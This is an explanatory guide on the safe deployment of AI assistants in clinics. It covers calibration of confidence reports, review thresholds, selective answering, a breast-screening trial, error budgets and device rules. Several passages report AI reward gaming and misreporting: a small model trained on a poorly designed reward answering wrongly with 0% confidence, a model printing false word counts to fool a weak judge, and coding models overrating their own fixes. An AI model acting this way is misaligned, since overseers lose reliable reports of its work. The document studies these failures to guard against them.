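At the doctor's practice, the assistant is much more likely to have an outdated belief about how well it reads handwriting than to be sabotaging the work. The harness can test for this by telling the assistant to try some of the letters it declines and having the pharmacist score the results before anything enters a record. If it gets 36 of 40 right, the assistant was wrong about its limits and the practice has been sending letters to the pharmacist unnecessarily, but if it gets only 10 right, the refusals were a useful warning.

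## Deciding when to act on the system's own reports

If the practice's assistant wrongly reports difficulty reading a letter, the pharmacist loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly reports confidence and nobody checks the list, a patient may go without a blood thinner. The practice can therefore add a check when the assistant reports difficulty, even without much proof that such reports are accurate. It should not remove a check because the assistant reports confidence until it has tested those reports on the same kind of task. A test on short letters doesn't justify skipping the check on long ones. A very high confidence rating doesn't justify skipping it either. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, work that Gemini 3 Pro rated close to 100% was correct only about 20% of the time.

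Reports of difficulty still have drawbacks. If the assistant flags 300 letters a month and each takes five minutes to read, the pharmacist spends 25 hours on them, and a long run of false alarms may make her careless. If she used to read every letter and now reads only the flagged ones, the unflagged letters also lose a check, just as they would if the assistant reported confidence in them. The practice can add flags to its existing checks straight away, but it needs the full test before it lets unflagged letters through unread.

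### Testing the reports

The test starts with letters for which the practice already has correct lists. For each letter, the harness stores the assistant's report next to the scored result. The harness should request the report with the same wording, and at the same point in the work, as in daily use, because forecasts made before the work and ratings made after it can differ in quality.

Next, the practice measures discrimination, which requires many failures as well as successes. The 100 tasks in the coding experiment were too few to settle whether GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews did better than guessing. The practice should also calculate the AUROC among long letters alone. If the assistant's confidence merely falls as the page count rises, it adds no information, because the harness already has the page count.

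If the reports separate good lists from bad ones, the practice recalibrates the reports to match the observed failure rates and chooses a threshold for review. It then tests that threshold, unchanged, on new letters.

The table shows how much the results depend on discrimination. It assumes a system that fails on 200 of 1,000 tasks and whose reports flag 300 of the 1,000. The last column gives the AUROC that would produce each result if the scores of successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width.

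| Share of failures flagged | Failures among the 700 unflagged tasks | Error rate in unflagged work | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (flags at random) | 140 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 38% | 124 | 17.7% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 100 | 14.3% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 20 | 2.9% | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.68 may look respectable, but it leaves one unflagged task in seven wrong.

Once the practice stops routinely reading unflagged letters, it still has to audit a random sample of them, because checking only flagged letters won't show which errors the system failed to flag. Suppose it audits 35 of 700 unflagged letters each month. At an error rate of 2.9%, it will find about one error, and at 14.3% it will find about five. If the rate were still 2.9%, it would find five or more less than 1% of the time. The practice can detect an increase that large within a month, but it could take many months to notice that the rate had merely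 doubled. As in the original test, the pharmacist should write her own list for each audited letter before looking at the system's.

### What recalibration can't correct

A common way to recalibrate is *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to past results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here, s is the score the system reported and p is the corrected probability of success. A program chooses a and b so that p fits the recorded outcomes as well as possible. As long as a is positive, tasks with higher scores still get higher probabilities, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

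GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, badly overrated its finished fixes when reviewing them. Kaddour and colleagues measured the mismatch with the *expected calibration error*, which groups similar estimates and averages the gap between the stated and observed success rates. Platt scaling lowered this error from 0.42 to 0.01. They don't report testing the fitted curve on other tasks, where the error would probably be higher. But even a perfect correction would have left the AUROC at 0.58.

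Because the estimates barely distinguish good fixes from bad ones, most of them have to fall fairly close to the model's true success rate of 35% once corrected. They show that the system is unreliable overall, which would stop a team from accepting fixes unchecked, but they give the team almost no help in choosing which fixes to check.

More cautious estimates also do little to separate successes from failures. Taking the lower of the model's estimates from before and after the work reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, but the AUROC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

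### When a review is worth its cost

Calibrated probabilities are needed to decide where to set the threshold. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the cost of an error, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c the cost of a review. A review prevents a loss of p × d × L on average, so it pays when

p > c / (d × L)

If a review costs 10, an error costs 400 and reviewers catch half of the errors, the threshold is 10 / (0.5 × 400) = 5%. If they catch only a third, as the doctors editing draft replies did, the threshold rises to 7.5%. Each review is worth less when reviewers catch fewer errors, so the rule leads to fewer reviews even though more errors get through. An organisation in that position should improve its reviewing before it adjusts the threshold.

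Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. If they spoil a share s of them, the threshold becomes (c + sL) / ((d + s)L). An s of 1% raises the threshold from 5% to 6.9%.

C. K. Chow analysed the underlying trade-off in 1970 for recognition machines that could reject an unclear case instead of guessing. Papers such as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) still cite his analysis. The costs in the example with 1,000 tasks and 300 flags are as follows.

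| Policy | Total cost if flags catch half the failures | Total cost if flags catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Review the 300 flagged tasks | 63,000 | 47,000 |
| Review everything | 50,000 | 50,000 |

If the flags catch half the failures, the error rate among unflagged tasks is 14.3%, well above the 5% threshold, so reviewing everything is cheapest. The flags could help decide what to review first on a busy day, but they don't justify skipping the rest. If they catch 90% of the failures, the error rate among unflagged tasks is 2.9%, and skipping those tasks saves 3,000.

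A deployment usually needs more than one threshold. If a missed blood thinner costs 4,000, the threshold for letters that might contain one drops to 0.5%. Hardly any self-report could show that the risk is that low, so the pharmacist should keep reading those letters whatever the assistant reports.

### A tested score in breast screening

The percentages that a language model writes in its answers are a form of stated confidence. An organisation can also use a numerical score from a program built for the task, once someone has tested that score against real outcomes. The score only has to rank cases well. It doesn't have to be a probability, because the organisation can use past outcomes to work out what each value means.

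Swedish breast screening provides the best evidence of what such a score can do. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the MASAI trial, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, explains the choice by citing earlier studies that had run the same version of the program on past mammograms. In those studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10.

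The trial's interim analysis gives the results by score for about 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | Two |

About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the detected cancers, so the second reader could help most there. These figures somewhat overstate the score's accuracy, because the top group got more attention and the radiologists could see the scores. In the earlier studies, only 45% of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screening rounds, had received the top score. These cancers matter most for judging whether the trial had removed too much checking.

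Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

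| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with the new method. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* goes further and reports fewer missed cancers, based on 82 interval cancers against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

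The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The program also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 to 10, which may explain much of the extra detection. The radiologists also saw every score. Lång and colleagues intended this to influence them, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women when scores were low and miss fewer cancers when scores were high. The trial took place at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and one make of mammography machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

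The mammography trial's precautions are a good model for other deployments. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the score removed only the second check. The standard procedure applied to the 0.8% of examinations for which the program failed to produce a score. The researchers also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. They tested a particular version of the program. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, so the same cut-off no longer selects the same cases.

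The trial didn't compare numerical scores with stated confidence, so none of this proves that scores are always better. The risk score also estimates whether a woman has cancer, not whether a reader has made a mistake. But it had passed a test on the same task before anyone relied on it, whereas the coding models' stated percentages would have failed one. The practice's own predictor, built from page count and scan quality, could be used the same way once it has passed such a test.

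### Selective answering with a statistical guarantee

In *selective answering*, the harness accepts an answer when its score passes a threshold and otherwise escalates the task to a person or a more closely checked process. Several research groups have tried to add a mathematical guarantee, often using *conformal* methods, which work with ranks.

Suppose the practice has 99 letters with known answers, and a program scores each possible dose, giving higher scores to doses the system rates as less likely. The practice records the score of the correct dose in each letter. If the next letter comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its correct dose is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest of the 100 scores. The harness can therefore list every dose in the new letter that scores no higher than the 90th lowest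 of the 99 recorded scores, and this list will include the correct dose at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, although its lists will be longer.

This guarantee covers the lists, but the practice wants to limit errors among the answers it accepts. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns that a guarantee about the lists generally doesn't limit those errors. Suppose the lists miss the correct dose in 100 of 1,000 letters, and the harness accepts an answer whenever the list contains only one dose, which happens in 500 letters. All 100 misses could be among those 500. One in five accepted answers would then be wrong, and the 90% guarantee would still hold.

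Directly controlling the error rate among accepted answers is harder. Let α be the highest acceptable rate. Each accepted right answer subtracts α from a running total, each accepted wrong one adds 1 − α, and the limit holds if the expected total is zero or less. With α at 5%, it takes 19 right answers to offset one error. As the harness loosens its threshold, the total falls slightly with each additional right answer and rises sharply with each wrong one, so a threshold can fail while a looser one passes.

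Choosing the loosest threshold that passes on the test letters is risky, because some thresholds pass by luck and this search tends to pick them. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which an earlier method with this rule exceeds its own error limit. This can happen even when the answers are ranked well.

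The paper's remedy starts from a strict threshold that separate data have shown to be safe by some margin. The harness may then loosen the threshold past a limited number of additional test answers. If no threshold passes, it accepts nothing. The margin depends on both the share of answers the strict threshold accepts and their accuracy. If it accepts 60% of letters with a 2% error rate and the limit is 5%, the margin is 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.018. With 1,000 test letters, the less cautious of the paper's two formulas would let the harness move the threshold past at most 18 more letters. Loosening the threshold therefore adds few accepted letters, and most of the benefit has to come from a good starting threshold.

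A simpler method is enough for many organisations. The practice can fix one threshold using old letters, then score the accepted answers in a fresh sample. If 300 accepted answers contain no errors, that puts the true error rate below about 1%. This estimate doesn't need correcting for a threshold that did well by chance, because the fresh letters weren't used to choose it.

Both approaches assume that future cases resemble the test cases. The conformal guarantee formally requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the post is enough to break this condition. Suppose the threshold accepts answers for 95% of short letters and 50% of long ones, and that 0.5% of the accepted answers for short letters and 10% of those for long letters are wrong. If a tenth of the post is long, about 1.0% of all accepted answers are wrong.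 If half of it is long, about 3.8% are wrong, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets thresholds on held-out data, and it explicitly claims no guarantee when the cases shift.

The guarantee is also an average. In the first of those two mixes, the accepted long letters fail at ten times the overall rate. The method by Wang and colleagues also averages over possible sets of test letters, so one practice's threshold may lead to a failure rate above the limit. A guarantee therefore doesn't replace the monthly audit, which examines the letters the practice actually accepted.

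### When developers train on the reports

A developer can train a model to report its confidence more accurately, but a badly designed reward can make the answers worse. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, was trained on this reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets.

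Adding a point for each correct answer helps only if the point carries enough weight. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². A model that has a chance p of being right, and honestly states it, can expect

p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 2, the expected reward is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better to give up on such questions and submit a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. With k = 1, the expected reward is p², which is never negative, so an honest attempt never has a lower expected reward than giving up.

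The small model behaved much as this predicts. Tan and colleagues tested it on a set of questions after removing some of the source documents. When the model was rewarded for correctness alone, its accuracy was 62.7% on easy questions and 21.0% on hard ones. With k = 2, accuracy was 53.0% and 9.6%, so the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. With k = 1, accuracy was 63.2% and 20.3%. Models rewarded for correctness alone were the most overconfident. These experiments used models with no more than about 4 billion parameters, and larger models may find other ways to exploit a reward.

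OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a "confession", an output separate from its answer that is rewarded only for honesty. A model that admits to cheating on a task earns reward for the admission and keeps whatever reward the cheating earned. If developers punished the model for what it admitted, they would teach it to stop admitting things.

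Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, tested confessions with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count, and the judge got worse at spotting failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%. Barak and colleagues think this happened because an admission is easy to write and verify, whereas the original task was neither easy to do nor easy to check.

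This is promising evidence from the method's own developer, but the method helps least with the failure that troubles the practice. Models' confessions were more often false when the fault came from confusion than when the models had cheated knowingly. A model that overlooks a dose has not detected an error it could report. In a small reproduction with an 8-billion-parameter model, the blogger abhishuoza likewise found that honesty depended heavily on whether the model could verify its own work. Confessions may also omit problems that nobody thought to ask about.

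An organisation can create similar pressure without training a system. If the practice rewrites its instructions until the assistant raises fewer flags, or chooses the supplier whose system raises the fewest, it may end up with a system that reports fewer problems but makes just as many mistakes. The practice should compare instructions and suppliers by how many real failures their flags catch per hour of the pharmacist's time.

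## Judging whether the redesigned task is good enough to deploy

Even when every accommodation helps, the redesigned task can still be too unreliable to use. To find out, the organisation has to compare the whole task's remaining error rate with a limit. It should set that limit before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever error rate the system achieved.

### From 400 serious errors to 60

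The figures in this example are invented. A clinic receives 10,000 letters a year, and an AI assistant summarises them for the doctors. In tests, 4% of the summaries contain a serious error, such as a wrong dose or a missing instruction to stop a drug. At that rate, it would make 400 serious errors a year. When the clinic's staff wrote the summaries, they made about 20 a year, so the clinic sets its limit at 20.

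The clinic starts by improving the input, which leaves 300 errors. Next, code compares every dose in a summary with the patient's record, and a staff member looks into the mismatches. This catches 180 errors and leaves 120. Finally, a reviewer reads each summary and catches half of the remaining errors, leaving 60.

The reviewer may do worse than that, because the errors that reach her are the ones the dose check missed. For example, an outdated dose that matches the patient's record will probably look familiar to her. If she catches only a fifth of the errors that reach her, 96 remain.

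| After this step | Errors a year if the reviewer catches half | Errors a year if she catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No accommodation | 400 | 400 |
| Better input | 300 | 300 |
| Dose check | 120 | 120 |
| Reviewer | 60 | 96 |

The redesigned task fails in both cases, even before the clinic allows for sampling error in the measured rates. To meet the limit, the reviewer would have to catch 100 of the 120 errors, or five in six. In the simulation described earlier, the doctors who edited AI-written replies caught about one in three.

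### The point at which the deployment changes

The clinic then checks which letters the 60 errors come from. Letters that list many medicines are a tenth of the total but account for 40 of the errors. If the clinic excludes those 1,000 letters, the assistant's remaining 9,000 summaries will contain 20 serious errors.

Until this step, the assistant still summarised every letter, so the clinic had only made accommodations. Excluding some letters changes the permitted use, so the clinic is now considering a different deployment. Staff will have to summarise 1,000 letters a year by hand, and someone will have to count the medicines in each letter before it reaches the assistant.

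Excluding the difficult letters also helps less than it appears to, because staff make mistakes too. If they make 5 serious errors in those 1,000 letters, the clinic's total is 25, still above the limit of 20, which was based on all 10,000 letters. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of the errors that reach her, and two thirds of those she misses are again in the difficult letters, the assistant's remaining errors alone total 32.

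If errors occur independently, a clinic that averages 20 errors a year will exceed the limit of 20 in about 44% of years. To stay within the limit in 95% of years, it needs an average of about 14.

### Signs that accommodation is the wrong response

The exclusion removed so many errors because most of them were in letters that the clinic could recognise in advance. If the 60 errors had been spread evenly, excluding a tenth of the letters would have removed only 6, and the clinic would have had to exclude two thirds of the letters to get down to 20 errors. When no visible feature predicts the errors, the clinic can only check everything, accept the errors or stop using the assistant.

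Accommodation is also a poor answer when the system's actions are irreversible. A wrong summary does no harm until somebody acts on it, so a later check can still help. If the assistant also sent prescriptions to the pharmacy, an error could reach the patient before anyone looked. The clinic should then let the assistant prepare the prescription and have a doctor send it, which again changes the permitted use. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could silence by waving at it. The manufacturer found that the sensor could also silence the alarm by accident, and recalled the product in 2014. The detector needed a failsafe because no gesture sensor is perfectly accurate and a silent alarm can kill.

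Sometimes checking the assistant's work takes longer than doing the work without it. Suppose a member of staff needs six minutes to summarise a letter and two to skim the assistant's summary, which catches half the errors. Catching five in six means reading the whole letter closely, which takes seven minutes. If the clinic has to catch that many to meet its error limit, it will spend more time on each letter than it did before it had an assistant. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about lawyers who draft motions with ChatGPT and lose the time they saved because they have to verify every citation and argument.

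A more basic problem arises when nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones, because there is no error rate to compare with a limit. Raji and colleagues describe how a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English exams on behalf of visa applicants in the UK. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office couldn't validate these results but started cancelling visas anyway. Experts' later estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. No accommodation could have made the results safe to act on until someone had established which accusations were true.

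Finally, an accommodation that works in tests won't protect the deployment if users can easily bypass it. If the clinic's staff paste a tenth of the letters into an ordinary chatbot because it is quicker, those letters skip the improved input, the dose check and the review. At the original 4% error rate, they alone would contain 40 serious errors, twice the limit. Raji and colleagues report that police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, although poor images make false matches more likely. Amazon advised police to set its face-matching service to a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but the advice was in manuals that users didn't read, and at least one police client didn't know about it. The harness can sometimes enforce such rules, for instance by rejecting poor photographs.

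### Tasks with no settled answer

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a preprint from July, proposes a theory of which tasks have a settled answer. Let X be the input and Y the right output. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the input. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. The "reliability ceiling" of a task is

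R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

A model can't add information that its input lacks. The share of the uncertainty about Y that its output resolves therefore can't exceed R*, however large the model is. The shortfall has two parts:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The part δᵣ comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, such as a patient's earlier record. The part δᵤ comes from questions with no fixed answer, such as matters of taste. Majumdar derives three treatments from this.

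| Type of task | Gap | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | None | Arithmetic, code with a complete specification | Automate it |
| Ideally verifiable | δᵣ only | Factual questions, medical diagnosis | Supply the missing information, then automate it |
| Unverifiable | δᵤ, perhaps with δᵣ | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Leave the subjective part to a person |

The advice to automate fully verifiable tasks doesn't follow from the theory, because the ceiling limits the best possible model, and a particular model may fall short of it. In the doctor's practice example, the long letters contain every dose, so the ceiling is 1, yet the assistant leaves out a dose in a fifth of them. Majumdar also uses the theory to explain the jagged frontier, citing the experiment with management consultants. But the clue that GPT-4 missed was in the interview notes it had received,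 so a low ceiling can't explain that failure. His other explanation, that some outputs let early errors spread further than others, might explain part of it.

Despite its name, R* also differs from accuracy. Suppose a drug comes in 16 equally likely doses, and a smudged letter narrows them to two. The uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 1, so R* is 3/4, but even a perfect reader would guess the right dose only half the time. The clinic therefore can't compare R* with its limit on errors. Majumdar derives a separate lower bound on the probability of failure, but notes that it is trivial when the input nearly determines the output, as in copying doses.

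He acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly. His indirect evidence is that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the best mathematics scores, where they have levelled off, are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but it could also reflect inconsistent grading of writing or a weakness that current models share.

The distinction between missing information and questions without a fixed answer is still useful, and the clinic can roughly test for it. Two doctors separately read 100 letters and name the most important action in each. Suppose they disagree on 20 letters, but on only 5 once they also see the patients' records. Then it is worth trying to give the assistant the records. The last 5 may have no settled answer, so a doctor should decide those. Agreement doesn't prove that the doctors are right, but if they still disagree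 after seeing the records, an error rate for that part of the task will probably mean little.

Majumdar also predicts that fixed fields and templates make it easier to catch errors while the output is being written. He says his results don't establish whether splitting a task into smaller ones has the same effect.

### Comparing the performance a task needs with what is likely

A task with a settled answer can still need more accuracy than the system can deliver. Saxena and colleagues call this gap an AI mismatch and want teams to look for it before they build anything. They reviewed 774 cases and drew up seven three-by-three grids, each comparing two factors.

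Three of the grids cover the main judgements: whether performance is likely to be good enough to be useful, whether it will differ between groups of people in ways that matter, and whether errors will be too frequent given the harm they cause. The other four help a team make those judgements by covering the quality of the data, important facts the data leave out, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how hard errors are to detect and repair.

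The clinic could place each class of letter on the grids separately. Errors in letters with many medicines are frequent, severe and hard to detect, so these letters belong in the high-risk corner of two grids. Errors in the other letters are just as severe but far less frequent.

One of the study's comparisons is between two systems that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, built to estimate a child's risk of entering foster care, both from patchy administrative records. One helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate a family, and a high enough score requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. A mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. The other, Hello Baby, identifies families with newborns who might benefit from extra support. Families can decline, and basic services are open to everyone, so a mistake does much less harm. Saxena and colleagues conclude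 that moderate accuracy is enough for Hello Baby but not for the hotline. The county reduced the harm from errors by using the predictions differently, which no change to the hotline system's input would have achieved.

The paper's introduction overstates the evidence about harm by describing all 774 cases as real-world harm. Its methods section counts only 261 such cases, and the rest are 449 industry case studies and 64 widely used applications. The team that designed the grids also chose the comparisons and already knew how each system had turned out. The study therefore doesn't show that a team using the grids in advance would predict failures better than one without them. The grids have no numerical thresholds, so they can help the clinic decide what to discuss but can't replace its limit of 20.

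### When the system should not be in use at all

Raji and colleagues argue that debates about fairness, trust and misuse usually assume that AI systems work, when many don't. If a product doesn't work, there are no benefits to weigh against its harms, and it shouldn't be on the market.

They support this with 283 failures from 2012 to 2021, from a database compiled by journalists. Some of the tasks were impossible, such as detecting criminality from a person's face. Others would need data that nobody has. Police departments have bought tools to predict crime, for example, but crime records partly reflect where police patrolled and which victims came forward. The remaining failures come from poor engineering, conditions that changed after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims by sellers. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit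 fraud.

We can't estimate from these cases what share of deployed systems fail, because journalists report failures more often than routine successes. The cases also predate most current uses of language models. But the argument about the order of questions doesn't depend on how common failures are. A team that has spent months on accommodations can easily forget to ask whether using the system is better than not using it.

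A fair comparison for the clinic has to include the dose check on staff-written summaries, since code can check those too. If the check catches 60% of the staff's errors, as it did with the assistant's, their errors fall from 20 a year to 8. With the assistant on the 9,000 easier letters and staff on the rest, the total is 22 a year, 20 from the assistant and 2 from staff. On the timings above, the assistant saves about 600 hours a year, before counting the time spent on mismatched doses. The clinic has to decide whether those hours are worth an additional 14 serious errors a year. They could be if the doctors use the time to prevent greater harm, but the clinic would need evidence of that. On these figures, the dose check is the most valuable part of the redesign, and the clinic could use it without the assistant.

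### Intended use in medical device rules

In medicine, the permitted use also has legal consequences. Under UK rules, software is a medical device if its *intended purpose* is medical, for example to diagnose or treat disease. The manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising define that purpose. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance published on 29 July by the MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator, applies this test to software that turns speech into notes. It doesn't cover the clinic's letters, but its examples are a close analogy.

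A product that turns a consultation into entries for a medicines list is not a device if a clinician reviews and confirms the entries and the product adds no recommendations of its own. The same goes for software that drafts a letter for a clinician to edit. An agent that saves its notes without review, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them is a device. Because that agent both skips review and makes medical decisions, the example doesn't settle whether skipping review alone would make a product a device. A maker's claims can also make a product a device, as when it advertises that a summariser "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

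The clinic's reviewer may therefore be part of the reason a product like this falls outside the device rules. Dropping her to save time could take the clinic beyond the use the manufacturer intended. But the examples only require a clinician to review the output, without specifying what share of the errors she must catch. A product can fall outside the rules whether she catches five errors in six or one in five, so its legal status is not evidence that the residual error rate is acceptable.

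The MHRA also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and tells manufacturers to start with the design, then add other protections. By that ranking, a harness that blocks a summary with a mismatched dose from being saved is better than a banner reminding users to check the doses.

This guidance is more specific than earlier NHS guidance, which, according to Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, treated AI transcribers as devices if they produced summaries for a medical purpose. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a letter issued alongside the new guidance, tells NHS organisations to look closely at what their chosen product can do and make sure it has any certification it needs.

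The United States also gives weight to human review. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions on 6 January 2026, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that many existing policies remain. Such software falls outside the device rules only if it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations and meets other criteria. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency also recommends stating the intended use, patient population and required inputs.

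### Who should decide, and what to record

The supplier and the team that built the accommodations should provide the evidence, but someone else should decide whether it is good enough. That person needs to understand the harm an error can do and have the authority to refuse deployment. Raji and colleagues describe how Idaho used a flawed formula to set limits on disability assistance, and the officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

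NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to assign a Clinical Safety Officer and complete the documents required by DCB0160, a clinical safety standard. These include a hazard log (a list of what could go wrong), a safety case (the argument that the risks are acceptable) and a monitoring plan. Organisations also have to assess the risks to patients' data. The guidance calls for users to approve outputs before anyone acts on them, and for organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Trials may last up to four months, and the supplier must still follow all the rules during them.

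At the clinic, the safety officer should make the decision with doctors who rely on the summaries and a manager who can provide staff to handle the excluded letters. The hazard log should list staff working around the system as a hazard, since NHS England warns that some may use products their organisation hasn't approved. The clinic's record of the decision, again with invented figures, might look like this.

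| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model version, harness, instruction and test dates |
| Proposed use | Summaries of letters without long medicine lists, for a clinician to approve before saving |
| Excluded work | About 1,000 letters a year, which staff summarise |
| Limit and its source | 20 serious errors a year across all letters, from an audit of staff summaries |
| Expected errors | 22 a year with the dose check on all summaries; 34 if the reviewer catches only a fifth |
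| Alternative | Staff summaries with the dose check: 8 errors a year, about 600 more hours of work |
| Known ways around the design | Staff pasting letters into an unapproved chatbot |
| Decision | Refused by the safety officer; dose check approved for staff summaries |

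## Retesting when the model changes

Suppose the practice splits long letters in two, which cut the share with an error from 20% to 8% in the earlier example. It then switches to a new model that makes mistakes on 1% of long letters, whether whole or split. If splitting still separates a drug from its dose in 2% of letters, it now raises the error rate from 1% to about 3%.

An accommodation assumes that a particular model can't do something reliably without help. That assumption may be false for the model's successor, and nothing draws attention to the change. tianpan.co's *The Scaffolding Audit* (2026) points out that a broken software component stops a program from building, but nothing happens when a workaround becomes unnecessary.

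### Context resets for a model that stopped early

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs too soon as its context filled up, a habit developers called "context anxiety". Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports the same habit from outside Anthropic. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had not noticed it in earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even with plenty of context left, and it consistently underestimated how much it had.

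Anthropic first tried compaction, in which the harness summarises the earlier part of a conversation and the same agent carries on. This wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the harness used context resets, which cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written summary of the work so far and the next steps. Resets solved the problem, but they made the harness slower and more complicated, used more tokens, and relied on the summary to include everything the next agent needed.

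Cognition found that a simpler change stopped Sonnet 4.5 from rushing. It enabled a context window of a million tokens but capped use at 200,000. The company also tried dropping its own memory system, because the model had started writing notes for itself, but performance fell because the notes left out important details. If a model's new behavior looks like it could replace an accommodation, that behavior needs testing too.

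The problem of stopping early largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and two later Anthropic posts describe it as gone. The engineer removed the resets, which Anthropic said had become "dead weight", and let the agents work in one continuous session with compaction.

The harness can also cause early stopping. *AutoLab* (2026) ran several models in a harness designed for short code repairs, and had to add an instruction to keep going because the models tended to submit their work too early on long optimisation jobs. Running the same tasks in a second harness is a way to find out whether the model or the harness is responsible.

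### Removing the sprints

The harness for Opus 4.5 had a planner, a builder and the separate evaluator described earlier. The builder worked in sprints, each covering one feature, and agreed with the evaluator beforehand on what would count as finished. The game-making program took ten sprints.

When the engineer first tried to simplify this harness, he cut it back drastically and added some new ideas at the same time. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. If five parts are removed at once and the score falls, any of 31 combinations of those parts could be responsible. The gain from removing a harmful part may also hide some of the loss from removing a useful one. So he started again and removed one part at a time.

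Opus 4.6 came out while he was doing this. He removed the sprints, and with the new model the builder worked coherently for over two hours without them. He kept the planner, because without it the builder started work before writing a specification and produced a program with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, though fewer tasks now needed it, and moved it to the end of the build. The music program took about four hours and cost $124.

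This is the developer's own account, based on few runs that he judged himself. It doesn't give scores for the same job with and without sprints. The model also changed while he was simplifying the harness, so the account can't show how much Opus 4.5 had needed the sprints.

### Memory and filtering on BrowseComp

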